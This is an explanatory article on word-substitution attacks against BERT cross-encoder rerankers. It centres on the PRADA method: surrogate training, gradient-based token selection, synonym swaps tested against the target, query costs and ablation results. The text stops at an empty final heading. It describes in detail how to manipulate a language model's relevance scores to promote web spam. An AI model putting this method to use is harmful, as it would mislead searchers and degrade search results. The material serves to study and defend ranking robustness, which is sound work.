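# Word-substitution attacks on BERT-style cross-encoder rerankers

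## How a reranker scores documents and what the attacker may change

A reranker reorders a short list of documents that a faster search method has already fetched for a query. A cross-encoder is a reranker that reads the query and one document as a single text and outputs one number, the relevance score. The cross-encoders covered here build on BERT, a neural network for text that Google released in 2018 and that others can fine-tune (train further) for their own tasks. In a word-substitution attack, an attacker replaces a few words of a document with near-synonyms so that the model ranks it higher but its meaning stays roughly the same to a reader.

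Web publishers have a motive for such attacks because they compete for positions in search results, and a search engine optimisation industry already serves them. The older practice is term spamming, in which a publisher stuffs a page with query words or with sentences from pages that already rank well. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who named the word-substitution task in *PRADA*, regard these attacks as a new type of web spam that existing filters may miss.

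### Two-stage search

Running BERT on every document for each query would take too much computation, so search engines usually rank in two stages. The first is keyword search, most often with BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. A precomputed index from words to documents makes this stage fast. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) gives tens of milliseconds as typical, even for web-sized collections. The reranker then scores only the candidates that BM25 returns, about 100 in most of the attack experiments.

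Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, were the first to use BERT as the second-stage reranker. They scored each query as one divided by the position of the first relevant result, or zero if none appeared in the top ten, and averaged these scores to get the mean reciprocal rank. BM25 alone scored 16.7 out of 100, and reranking its top 1,000 passages with the larger version of BERT raised the score to 36.5.

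This design is still widely used, although much newer rerankers exist. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised neural rerankers as the standard for production systems. In its tests, a small cross-encoder took 0.13 seconds per query, while a reranker with seven billion parameters took almost 22 seconds. On web queries from a 2019 evaluation, the cross-encoder raised nDCG@10, a measure of the quality of the first ten results, from BM25's 0.497 to 0.732, close to the 0.748 of the much slower GPT-4o-mini. It often scored below BM25 on questions that require reasoning. In a medical test in *Listwise Cross-Encoder Fine-Tuning vs. Agentic Instruction Tuning for LLM Rerankers* (2026), a cross-encoder with 109 million parameters, fine-tuned for the task, beat a general reranker with four billion.

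The first stage also limits the attacker, because the reranker only scores documents that BM25 retrieves. Most attack experiments take the candidate list as given and measure where the changed document ranks within it. On a live search engine, BM25 would have to retrieve the changed page again, and a swap that removed a query word could remove the page from the list.

### How BERT reads a query and a document

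BERT receives the query and document as one sequence of tokens: an opening marker, the query, a separator, the document, and a closing separator. Each token enters as the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, the part of the input it belongs to (query or document), and its position. Each layer, of which the base version has twelve, then updates every token's vector using the vectors of all the others, so query and document words affect each other's vectors from the first layer. A bi-encoder instead processes the query and document separately and then compares the results.

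Only the vector of the opening marker counts in the end. If $T$ is that vector after the last layer, the relevance score is

$$s = \mathrm{softmax}(TW + b)_1$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and the softmax turns two outputs, "relevant" and "not relevant", into probabilities. Fine-tuning on labelled pairs pushes $s$ towards 1 for relevant documents and towards 0 for the rest.

Unlike keyword search, such a model can recognize some related meanings. Lin, Nogueira and Yates cite the query "international art crime", for which a BERT ranker picked out a sentence about armed robbers taking Renaissance paintings from a gallery in Zurich, although the sentence shares no words with the query. The attacks succeed to the extent that replacing words with synonyms changes the model's scores even though it can recognize related meanings.

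The model scores each document separately, so editing the target document, the one the attacker wants to move, changes only that document's score. The document rises one place when its score passes that of the document above it. A very small gain is enough when neighbouring scores are close.

Tokens are often parts of words. BERT's tokenizer has a vocabulary of around 30,000 pieces and splits any word outside it, so a small vocabulary can cover text with millions of distinct words. "Walking" stays whole, "biking" becomes "bi" and "king", and "adversarial" becomes "ad", "vers", "aria" and "l". The pieces need not have any meaning. Two words that a reader would treat as interchangeable can therefore reach the model in quite different forms, one as a single token and the other as several fragments.

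BERT also can't take inputs longer than 512 tokens, because Google pretrained it on sequences up to that length and it has no position vectors beyond it. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the input length. Nogueira and Cho cut queries to 64 tokens and then trimmed the passage until everything fitted. For longer documents, an engineer can either cut off the end or split the text into chunks, score each one and combine the scores, for instance by taking the highest. If the system truncates, an attacker's edits past the cut have no effect. If it takes the highest chunk score, an edit raises the document's score only if it raises the score of the best chunk or lifts another chunk's score above it.

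### The MS MARCO collections

Many of the experiments use MS MARCO, a public dataset that Microsoft built from anonymised questions to its search engine Bing. It has a passage collection of 8,841,823 short texts and a document collection of 3,213,835 web pages, according to *Interpretable & Time-Budget-Constrained Contextualization for Re-Ranking* (2020). Wu and colleagues report that passages average 58 words and documents average 1,129. A typical passage therefore fits into BERT whole, while a model that truncates its input processes less than half of a typical document.

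Human annotators marked an average of one relevant passage per query. The marks are incomplete, and *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019) cautions that an unmarked passage may still be relevant. Wu and colleagues chose MS MARCO partly because a document picked from the list is unlikely to be the relevant one, so promoting it does harm. That is probably right for most of the list, but some of the documents they promoted may already have deserved a higher rank.

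### The attack, formally

Let $q$ be the query, $L$ the ranked list, $d$ the target document and $d^{adv}$ the changed version. Wu and colleagues require that

$$\mathrm{Rank}_L(q, d^{adv}) < \mathrm{Rank}_L(q, d) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(d, d^{adv}) \geq \epsilon$$

A smaller rank number means a better position, $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and $\epsilon$ is the minimum similarity the attacker must preserve. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) gives a second definition, which instead limits how many words the attacker may change and what may replace them. In a document of $M$ words, the attacker may change at most $\delta \cdot M$ words, replacing each only with a word from its synonym set, its list of allowed replacements. With $\delta$ at 10 per cent, the attacker may change up to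 five words in an average MS MARCO passage and 112 in an average document.

The two definitions are not equivalent, because a similarity threshold constrains the text as a whole and in principle permits any kind of edit, while a word budget constrains each swap but does not ensure that the resulting sentence is grammatical. Wu and colleagues combine them, capping the number of altered tokens and the number of synonyms per word in addition to setting a similarity threshold. Neither definition includes a human reader's judgment. The constraints are meant to produce imperceptibility, which means that neither a reader nor an automatic check can tell that someone altered the document, but whether they do so has to be tested empirically.

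These attacks replace words with synonyms rather than alter characters because a well-placed synonym leaves no spelling or grammar errors. In the 2023 journal version of *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that misspelling words, or deleting, inserting or reordering them, tends to break a text's grammar or natural flow, so a spelling or grammar checker can catch the change.

Adversarial examples come from image recognition, where they are easier to make. An image is a grid of numbers. The attacker computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to each pixel most affects the model's output, and changes the pixels slightly in that direction. If the change is small enough, people can't see it. BERT represents words as vectors, so the attacker can follow a gradient there too, but the step will nearly always end at a point that corresponds to no word. The attacker must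 then use a real word nearby, which may change the score less than the gradient predicted, or even in the wrong direction. The new word may also spoil the sentence. Early attacks on text classifiers that simply took the nearest word produced gibberish. Ranking adds another difficulty, because an attack on a classifier only has to change one label, while an attack on a ranker has to move a document above others.

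### Where the synonyms come from

An attacker needs near-synonyms for any word, and ordinary word vectors are a poor source of them. Widely used pretrained vectors such as GloVe place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, which antonyms do as much as synonyms. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive". An attack that used these vectors could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

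Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing word vectors using 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs from dictionaries. The distance $d$ between two words is one minus the cosine of their vectors. The procedure minimises the sum of three penalties. Each antonym pair adds $\max(0, 1 - d)$, which is zero once the two vectors are at right angles. Each synonym pair adds $d$, so minimising it draws the two vectors together. The third penalty applies when words that were close in the original space drift apart, to preserve the information the vectors captured from large amounts of text. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

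The last of these is a verb, so it could not replace "expensive" in any sentence. For "British" the five new neighbours were "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain", and none of them is a suitable replacement either. Counter-fitted embeddings are much better than raw ones at keeping opposites out, but two words that are close in the adjusted space are not always interchangeable. Wu and colleagues accept a word as a synonym if its cosine similarity with the original is at least 0.5, regardless of the surrounding sentence.

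### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of the attack depends largely on the attacker's access to the target model, the ranking model under attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a score-based black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters but sees each candidate's relevance score, and can therefore tell whether a swap helped even if the document's rank did not change. In a decision-based black-box attack, the attacker sees only the rank positions, and cannot distinguish a swap that raises the score without changing the document's rank from one that has no effect on the score.

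Wu and colleagues work with decision-based access because real search engines show little besides positions. This is the most realistic of these settings, but it still assumes that the attacker can repeatedly submit altered versions of a page and check where each one ranks. According to the survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024), attackers usually make up for the missing gradients with a surrogate model. They train the surrogate to imitate the target model, compute gradients on it, and rely on the resulting edits to work on the target too.

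### Measuring an attack

Wu and colleagues introduced the success rate, the share of attacked documents that end up at least one place higher:

$$SR = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{r_q}{N_q}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of test queries, $N_q$ the number of documents attacked for query $q$, and $r_q$ the number of those that rose. Two further measures concern the edit itself. The perturbation percentage is the share of words that changed:

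$$PP = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of changed words}}{\text{number of words in the document}}$$

The semantic similarity score uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. If $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of the original and the changed document, the score is their cosine:

$$SS = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose the target document is "The clinic offers cheap flu vaccines to children every winter", and it ranks 60th for some query. The attacker replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive", and the document moves up to rank 59. Any rise in rank counts as a success, so the success rate for this one query and document is 100 per cent. One of the ten words has changed, so the perturbation percentage is 10. Similarity is the cosine between the encoder's vectors for the original and changed texts. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, but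 this example uses two. If the vectors are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which papers often print as 96.

The similarity score can miss odd word swaps in long texts. For speed, Wu and colleagues used an encoder that starts by averaging the vectors of all the words, and a single swap in a document of 1,129 words hardly changes that average, even if it looks odd to a reader. They therefore also report a version that compares the texts sentence by sentence. The success rate does not measure how far a document rises, and would also have been 100 per cent if the clinic's page had jumped from rank 60 to rank 1. For this reason, some later papers add the rank boost, the average number of places an attacked document rises, which is one in the example.

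## How PRADA chooses and replaces words

PRADA, short for Pseudo-Relevance based ADversarial ranking Attack, raises a document's position using only the ranks that the target model returns. Wu and colleagues give the same algorithm in the 2022 preprint and the 2023 journal version. It has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate model on the target model's own results.
2. Use the surrogate's gradients to find the tokens that most affect the document's score.
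3. Shift the vectors of those tokens in the direction that should raise the document.
4. Replace the words behind those tokens with synonyms, one at a time, and keep each swap only if the target model then ranks the document higher.

The attacker needs the target model only for steps 1 and 4. Steps 2 and 3 run on the surrogate, whose parameters the attacker knows.

### Training the surrogate

The attacker starts with a collection of queries, which need not include the one under attack. For each query, the target model returns its ranking of 100 candidates. The attacker labels the top document relevant and the other 99 irrelevant, then fine-tunes a fresh copy of BERT, the surrogate, on these labels. This labeling method comes from pseudo-relevance feedback, an older search technique in which the system assumes that its first few results are relevant. That assumption is often wrong, but this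 does little harm here because the surrogate has to reproduce the target model's preferences, including its mistakes.

For a top document $d^+$ and one of the others, $d^-$, the training penalty is

$$\max(0, \beta - f_s(q, d^+) + f_s(q, d^-))$$

where $f_s$ is the surrogate's score and $\beta$ is a margin, set to 1. The penalty disappears once the top document outscores the other by at least 1. The surrogate's score is a single raw output, so unlike the probability $s$ in the previous section it can exceed 1.

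Wu and colleagues label only one document relevant because nearly every MS MARCO query has only one marked answer. This discards the target model's ordering of the other 99. Chen, He and colleagues (2023) used more of the ranking when they reran PRADA as a baseline in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*. For each query, they trained the surrogate on all 406 pairs among the top 29 documents, teaching it to prefer the higher-ranked document in each pair.

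The surrogate in the original experiments ranked almost as well as the target model it imitated. On passages, its mean reciprocal rank was 33.1 out of 100, against 34.4 for the target. These scores are based on human relevance judgments, so they show that the two models are about equally good, but are only indirect evidence that they agree on individual documents. Imitation was also easy because both models started from the same pretrained BERT. An attacker who does not know the target's architecture would usually lack that advantage.

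### Replacing the rank with a loss

Ideally the attacker would search directly for the edit that gives the document the smallest rank number. A document's rank is one plus the number of rivals that score higher:

$$\mathrm{Rank}_L(q, d) = 1 + \sum_{d' \in L \setminus d} \mathbb{I}\{f(q, d') > f(q, d)\}$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A document's rank changes only when its score passes another document's, so the derivative of the rank is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the rank jumps. The attacker therefore can't use this derivative to find changes that improve the rank, even on a surrogate whose parameters are all known.

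Wu and colleagues replace the rank with a pairwise hinge loss, which adds up one penalty for each rival $d'$:

$$L_{RA}(q, d+p; L) = \sum_{d' \in L \setminus d} \max(0, \beta - f_s(q, d+p) + f_s(q, d'))$$

Here $p$ is the change to the document and $\beta$ is again 1. A rival adds nothing to the loss if the target document outscores it by the full margin. Otherwise, it adds a penalty proportional to the shortfall.

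Suppose the target document scores 2.0 and its two rivals score 2.5 and 1.2. The first rival adds 1 − 2.0 + 2.5 = 1.5 to the loss. The second adds 1 − 2.0 + 1.2 = 0.2. The target document already ranks above the second rival, but its lead of 0.8 is smaller than the margin of 1. The total loss is 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. The next table shows what happens as the target document's score rises.

| Target document's score | Penalty from rival at 2.5 | Penalty from rival at 1.2 | Loss | Rank |
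|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 2.2 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 2.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between 2.0 and 2.2, the rank stays the same but the loss falls, which gives the attacker a usable gradient. With a margin of 1, every rival that outscores the document adds more than 1 to the loss, so the loss is always at least the rank minus one. A loss below 1 therefore guarantees first place, at least in the surrogate's ranking.

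The loss influences the choice of words less than its formula might suggest, because editing the target document doesn't change the rivals' scores. If $k$ rivals still contribute a penalty, the gradient of the loss is $-k$ times the gradient of the document's own score. Gradient descent on the loss therefore moves in the same direction as gradient ascent on the score, and $k$ affects only the length of the step.

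### Finding the important tokens

For each token $h_i$ of the document, with embedding $e_{h_i}$ in the surrogate, PRADA computes the squared length of the gradient:

$$I_{h_i} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_{RA}}{\partial e_{h_i}} \right\rVert_2^2$$

The gradient has one number for each coordinate of the embedding, and the token's importance is the sum of the squares of these numbers. With two coordinates instead of BERT's 768, a token with gradient (3, 4) would get 9 + 16 = 25 and a token with gradient (1, 0) would get 1. A small shift in the first token's vector can change the loss five times as much as an equally small shift in the second's.

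PRADA sorts the tokens by importance and keeps the top $m$, which Wu and colleagues set to 50 for documents and 20 for passages. It swaps at most $m$ tokens, so it may try to replace about a third of an average 58-word passage.

Attacks on text classifiers often measure a word's importance by deleting it and recording how much the model's confidence drops, which takes one query per word. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) warns that methods that ignore the number of queries will fail wherever the target limits queries. Deletion would also work poorly for an attacker who sees only ranks, since removing a single word often leaves the rank unchanged. The surrogate avoids both problems because one backward pass through it gives the gradients for all the tokens without querying the target.

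A large gradient shows that the score is sensitive to a token, but not that any synonym lies in a helpful direction. The gradient also describes only the effect of very small shifts, and swapping a word is a large one. *One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reuses both the hinge loss and the squared gradient to decide where to insert a single word. It uses the gradient only to shortlist 20 positions, then inserts the word at each one and compares the resulting scores. PRADA instead uses the gradient again to estimate what a better word would look like.

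### Moving the word vectors

In the third step PRADA treats the embeddings of the $m$ important tokens as numbers that it can adjust freely. It moves them by a version of projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking image models. If $d_t$ stands for the document's embeddings after $t - 1$ moves and $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss at that point, one move is

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \alpha \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert_2^2}$$

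PRADA makes three such moves with a step size $\alpha$ of 45, recomputing the gradient each time.

PRADA divides this step size by the squared length of the gradient. If the loss were linear near the current point, and if the squared length covers all the moved tokens together, each move would lower the loss by exactly 45. With 60 rivals still contributing to the loss, this corresponds to a rise of 45 / 60 = 0.75 in the document's score. The real loss is curved, so the actual change may differ a good deal.

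The "projected" part of the method normally pulls the result back whenever it strays too far from the starting point. In an image attack, this clipping keeps the change invisible. Wu and colleagues removed it because it restricted the movement of the vectors and gave poor results. Without it, the method is ordinary gradient descent, and three moves may leave a vector far from that of any real word. This does not by itself make the text look odd, because the vectors only guide the choice among synonyms. The fourth step limits what may appear in the document.

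### Choosing a synonym

PRADA goes through the important tokens from most to least important. If a token is a fragment, the method first recovers the whole word. It then collects up to $S$ of the word's neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings of Mrkšić and colleagues, keeping only those whose cosine similarity with the word is at least 0.5. Each candidate also needs a vector in the surrogate's embedding space, because the third step took place there. A candidate that BERT splits into pieces gets the average of the pieces' vectors.

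Wu and colleagues describe the choice among these candidates inconsistently. In the text, they first say that PRADA compares each candidate with the moved vector from step 3, as the method's logic requires. In the next sentence, they say that it picks the candidate most similar to the original word. The pseudocode also refers to the original word, specifically its counter-fitted vector.

Comparing candidates with the moved vector instead of the original can change which word goes into the document. Suppose the original word has the vector (3, 1) in the surrogate's space and step 3 moves it to (1, 2). A candidate at (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.99 with the original vector and 0.80 with the moved one. A second candidate, at (1, 3), has 0.60 with the original and 0.99 with the moved one. Comparing with the moved vector selects the second candidate, while comparing with the original selects the first,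 and step 3 then has no effect on the choice.

The pseudocode cannot be right as printed, because cosine similarity is undefined between vectors with different numbers of dimensions. Counter-fitted vectors have 300 dimensions because, as Karmakar and colleagues note, they derive from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, while the base version of BERT uses 768. In their own method, Karmakar and colleagues keep the two spaces separate, using counter-fitted vectors only to compare meanings and the ranker's embeddings only for gradients. Chen and colleagues describe PRADA as finding synonyms in the perturbed embedding space, which also supports the reading that it compares candidates with the moved vector. The choice may matter little in practice, because replacing step 3 with random movement barely lowered PRADA's success rate.

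### Keeping only the swaps that help

PRADA then swaps in the chosen synonym and submits the document to the target model. If the rank improves, PRADA keeps the swap and tests the next word in the altered document. If not, it restores the original word. It makes a single pass through the important tokens, trying one synonym for each, without revisiting earlier decisions.

This test corrects for mistakes in the surrogate. If a swap looks promising on the surrogate but fails on the target model, the attacker uses one query and leaves the text unchanged. The document therefore cannot end up ranked lower than it started, as long as the competing documents stay the same.

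The rule also rejects swaps that raise the document's score without improving its rank. Suppose the document scores 0.3 below the one ranked above it, and two different swaps would each raise its score by 0.2. Neither swap alone changes the rank, so PRADA rejects both, although together they would have moved the document up one place.

PRADA often rejects substitutions. It changed 4.0 per cent of the average document, while simple baselines that replaced all 50 selected words changed 13.0 per cent. On passages, with 20 selected words, PRADA changed 7.8 per cent and the baselines changed 24.5 per cent. PRADA therefore seems to keep roughly a third of its possible swaps, although some of the difference must come from tokens that have no suitable synonym or belong to the same word.

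PRADA keeps replacing words after the document's rank first improves, so its perturbation percentage includes later swaps made to raise the rank further. This percentage therefore does not show the fewest edits needed to improve the rank.

*GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) applies a version of PRADA's acceptance rule to systems that retrieve text for a language model to answer from. Its rank-only attack, which trains no surrogate, changes words in the query instead of the document. It keeps a synonym only if the passages originally retrieved become less prominent in the results, and checks at every swap that the altered query stays similar enough to the original. Wu and colleagues list a similar whole-text threshold among their constraints, but their pseudocode never computes it and uses the 0.5 threshold for individual words instead.

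### An example: "government does do"

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with the query "government does do" and a question-and-answer page about the government of Japan. The target model ranked the page 60th before the attack and 35th after it. In the extract that they print, eight words change:

| Original word | Replacement |
|---|---|
| today | currently |
| answered | answer |
| constitutional | constitution |
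| it | he |
| useful | helpful |
| have | has |
| type | types |
| canada | canadian |

The page already contained "government" several times, but none of the replacements is a word from the query, so keyword matching cannot explain the rise. Under the acceptance rule, each swap must have raised the page at least one place when PRADA tried it, including the change from "it" to "he", which has no apparent connection with the query.

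For comparison, Wu and colleagues also attacked the page with keyword stuffing. They overwrote a stretch of its text with repetitions of the three query words, and the page reached only rank 38. The stuffed version is obvious spam, whereas a reader might not notice anything wrong with PRADA's version.

A careful reader would probably notice the swaps. "Currently" and "helpful" fit their sentences, but the other six introduce an error or change the sense. The altered page contains "constitution monarchy" and "what kind of government did japan has?", and compares Japan's system to "the types of government like canadian". Wu and colleagues expect synonym swaps to keep the grammar correct, but the algorithm does not ensure this. Related forms such as "canada" and "canadian" are close together in the counter-fitted space, and the algorithm does not check whether the new word is the right part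 of speech.

The replacements in this example add no query words, but PRADA can insert a query word whenever it is a close enough neighbour of a word in the document. Chen and colleagues give a case with the query "what age can you wear baby on back in a carrier?" and a passage that begins with advice to carry a baby in a sling. The passage originally ranked 88th. In two runs with different surrogates, PRADA replaced "carry" with "wear", which is in the query, and the passage reached ranks 27 and 28. In a third run, "carry" stayed and the passage reached only rank 65. The runs also differed in other words, so the comparison only suggests that adding "wear" helped. Still, a count of successful synonym attacks may include some that worked partly by adding query words.

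### How many queries the attack needs

PRADA queries the target model to train the surrogate and then to test word swaps. Training takes one model query for each search query in the training collection, for which Wu and colleagues used the MS MARCO test queries. Microsoft lists 6,837 of these for the passage collection and 5,793 for the document collection. Each of the document queries has 100 candidates, so the target model has to score 579,300 query-document pairs. Testing the swaps takes at most one model query per important token. Wu and colleagues give no total, but their settings imply the following upper limits for an experiment with 200 search queries and nine target documents for each.

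| Purpose | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Training the surrogate | 5,793 | 6,837 |
| Finding the starting ranks | 200 | 200 |
| Testing swaps in 1,800 texts | 90,000 | 36,000 |
| Total | 95,993 | 43,037 |

The number of synonyms per word does not affect the query count, because PRADA submits only the best candidate to the target. To promote a single page, an attacker uses nearly all the queries to train the surrogate, with 5,793 for training and at most 50 for the swaps. If the attacker targets many pages, the swaps account for most of the queries.

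In the laboratory these queries take little computation, because only the altered document needs a new score, which a script can compare with the stored scores of competing documents. The search on the surrogate takes longer. Chen and colleagues' own method needed 11.3 hours to alter 5,000 passages on one graphics card, about eight seconds each, and PRADA was slower. Wu and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation, since every document requires a separate search.

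On a live search engine, the two kinds of query would differ greatly in difficulty. To train the surrogate, the attacker would only have to run ordinary searches and download the pages they return. But at ten results per screen, running 5,793 searches to a depth of 100 would mean opening 57,930 screens, which a search engine might well notice and block. Chen and colleagues consider such data collection infeasible in some real situations.

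To test a swap on a real search engine, the attacker would have to publish the altered page, wait for the search engine to re-index it, and then look up its new position. The tests have to run one after another because each starts from the text the previous one left. If re-indexing took a day, 50 tests would take 50 days. During that time, other publishers would edit their pages and the search engine might change how it ranks pages, so the page could rise or fall for reasons other than the latest swap. PRADA would then keep useless swaps and reject useful ones. Wu and colleagues leave an attack on a real search engine to future work.

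An attacker could avoid most of these queries by testing the swaps on the surrogate and publishing only the final text. Chen and colleagues describe their runs of PRADA as a word-by-word search on the surrogate, and they varied how much the surrogate had learned from the target. They attacked passages ranked between 51st and 100th, changing at most 20 tokens in each. With a surrogate trained on 6,837 queries to the target, 77.9 per cent of the passages rose, compared with 69.6 per cent for 200 queries. A third surrogate was trained without the target's results, on a separate public set of questions. It raised 71.5 per cent of the passages, even though on average it shared fewer than three of its top ten results with the target. The average passage rose 23 places with the best surrogate and 19 with the one that needed no queries.

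## What PRADA achieved and which of its steps mattered

PRADA raised almost every text it attacked by at least one place in the ranking. The experiments suggest that most of this success came from testing swaps on the target model, and much less from the gradients that guided the choice of words.

### The main results

Wu and colleagues drew 200 queries at random from each MS MARCO collection. For each query they attacked nine of the 100 candidates, one from each block of ten ranks from 11–20 to 91–100, which gives 1,800 attacks per collection. They left out the top ten because an attacker has little reason to promote a document that is already there. The target model was BERT-base, fine-tuned on the training queries of the same collection.

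The PRADA paper compares its attack with ten simpler ones, each of which overwrites about 50 words of a document or 20 words of a passage. Eight of these pick words by a fixed rule, such as the first or last words of the text, and replace each one with a random word or its nearest neighbour in the GloVe vectors. The other two are old spam techniques. Repetition overwrites a stretch of text with query words, and stitching overwrites it with text from documents that rank higher. The table shows PRADA, both spam techniques and three of the eight rule-based attacks. All figures are percentages except the similarity scores, which are cosines multiplied by 100.

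| Attack | Success, documents | Words changed | Similarity | Success, passages | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7 | 4.0 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 7.8 | 93.2 |
| Repetition | 93.1 | 12.8 | 87.9 | 99.5 | 24.0 | 85.6 |
| Stitching | 70.9 | 12.9 | 91.2 | 59.9 | 24.3 | 86.8 |
| First words, random replacements | 65.9 | 13.0 | 90.9 | 9.3 | 24.5 | 78.1 |
| First words, nearest neighbours | 41.9 | 13.0 | 94.3 | 14.8 | 24.5 | 85.9 |
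| Last words, nearest neighbours | 8.2 | 13.0 | 94.7 | 22.7 | 24.5 | 86.2 |

On documents, PRADA beat repetition by 3.6 percentage points, or about 65 of the 1,800 texts. On passages, repetition failed on about nine texts and PRADA on about 155. Wu and colleagues suggest that a short passage contains too few important words for PRADA to choose from. Short passages help repetition, since query words make up about 24 per cent of a stuffed passage and each one adds an exact match with the query.

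The comparison favours PRADA because only PRADA tests each swap on the target model and undoes those that don't help. The ten simpler attacks make all their replacements without testing any. An attacker allowed 50 queries could also test random replacements one at a time, but none of the ten baselines does this. The table therefore can't show whether PRADA chooses better words or just benefits from the testing.

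Oddly, overwriting the first 50 words of a document with random words raised its ranking in 65.9 per cent of cases. Even a pointless edit can have a success rate well above zero, because one that shifts scores up as often as down would raise nearly half of all documents if the shifts were large enough to move them past their neighbours. On passages, the same kind of edit succeeded only 9.3 per cent of the time, perhaps because it overwrote about a quarter of each short passage.

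### How many words PRADA changed

Wu and colleagues report shares of words rather than counts, but the baselines make it possible to estimate the counts. Replacing 50 words of a document gives a perturbation percentage of 13.0. PRADA's 4.0 per cent should then correspond to

$$50 \times \frac{4.0}{13.0} \approx 15 \text{ words.}$$

For passages, the same calculation gives 20 × 7.8 / 24.5, or about six words. These estimates assume that PRADA changed about as many words in long texts as in short ones. Multiplying the average passage length of 58 words by 7.8 per cent gives a lower estimate, between four and five words.

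For documents, using the average length of 1,129 words would give a very different answer, because 4.0 per cent of that is 45 words. Wu and colleagues probably counted only the part of the document that the model reads, since 50 words are 13.0 per cent of about 385 words, which is roughly what fits into BERT's 512 tokens. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024), which re-ran PRADA, also cuts documents at 512 tokens and cites Wu and colleagues for the practice. In a whole document of average length, 15 words would be only 1.3 per cent.

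The similarity scores hardly reflect these differences. Replacing the last 50 words of a document with their nearest neighbours gave a similarity of 94.7, compared with 95.2 for PRADA's 15 or so swaps.

### Removing one step at a time

Wu and colleagues ran an ablation to find out which steps matter, disabling parts of the method and measuring the success rate again. One variant picks the words to attack at random instead of by gradient. Another moves the word vectors in random directions. A third drops the final step and replaces each important word with the word nearest to its moved vector, without using a synonym list or testing the swap on the target model. The last variant moves the vectors in random directions and also drops the final step.

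| Choice of words | Direction of movement | Synonyms and testing | Success, documents | Success, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient | Yes | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| Gradient | Random | Yes | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| Random | Gradient | Yes | 86.1 | 87.1 |
| Gradient | Gradient | No | 39.6 | 47.8 |
| Gradient | Random | No | 5.8 | 10.6 |

Without the final step, following the gradient instead of a random direction raises the success rate on documents from 5.8 to 39.6 per cent. With the final step, the same change adds only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. So the gradient does contain useful information about which words raise the model's score, but an attacker who can test swaps on the target hardly needs it. A small effect would also be expected if the code followed the published pseudocode, which does not use the moved vector.

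The choice of words matters somewhat more. Picking them at random lost 10.6 points on documents, or about 190 of the 1,800, and 4.3 points on passages. The smaller loss on passages makes sense because 20 random words cover a large part of a short text and will often include the important ones.

Wu and colleagues did not run a variant that picks both the words and the directions at random but keeps the synonyms and the testing, which would be almost pure trial and error. If the losses in success rate from the two random choices added up, this variant would succeed on about 84 per cent of documents and 86 per cent of passages.

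Trial and error can reach a high success rate even when each try is unlikely to help, provided the attack gets enough tries and keeps every gain. Suppose that each swap had only a 5 per cent chance of improving the document's rank, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 swaps fail would be $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08, so the attack would succeed 92 per cent of the time. With 20 swaps it would succeed 64 per cent of the time. Real swaps are not independent, and PRADA's succeed far more often than 5 per cent of the time, since it keeps about 15 of at most 50. Wu and colleagues' results also fit this pattern. When they varied the number of important tokens from 10 to 60, more documents rose in rank as PRADA had more tokens to try.

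The ablation variants remove the whole final step, which contains both the synonym list and the test on the target, so the drop from 96.7 to 39.6 per cent doesn't show how much each contributes. The variants without this step also changed fewer words than their description implies. Replacing all 50 important words should give a perturbation percentage of about 13, but Wu and colleagues report 4.5. One possible reason is that the word nearest to the moved vector was often the original word.

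Chen and colleagues' re-run roughly separates the effect of the synonyms from the effect of testing on the target, because it kept the synonyms but searched on the surrogate. Even with the best surrogate, 77.9 per cent of passages rose, compared with 91.4 per cent in the original experiment. Some of this difference probably comes from testing on the target, but some must have other causes, because Chen and colleagues attacked a better reranker (mean reciprocal rank 39.5, against 34.4) and note that weaker rerankers are easier to attack.

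Testing swaps on the target model requires queries. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that PRADA needed an average of 218.4 queries to the target, the most of any attack compared. The paper's own attack, in which a large language model edits the document, needed 25. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute much of their attack's advantage to not training a surrogate, so their count for PRADA probably includes more than the swap tests.

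### Full access to the target model

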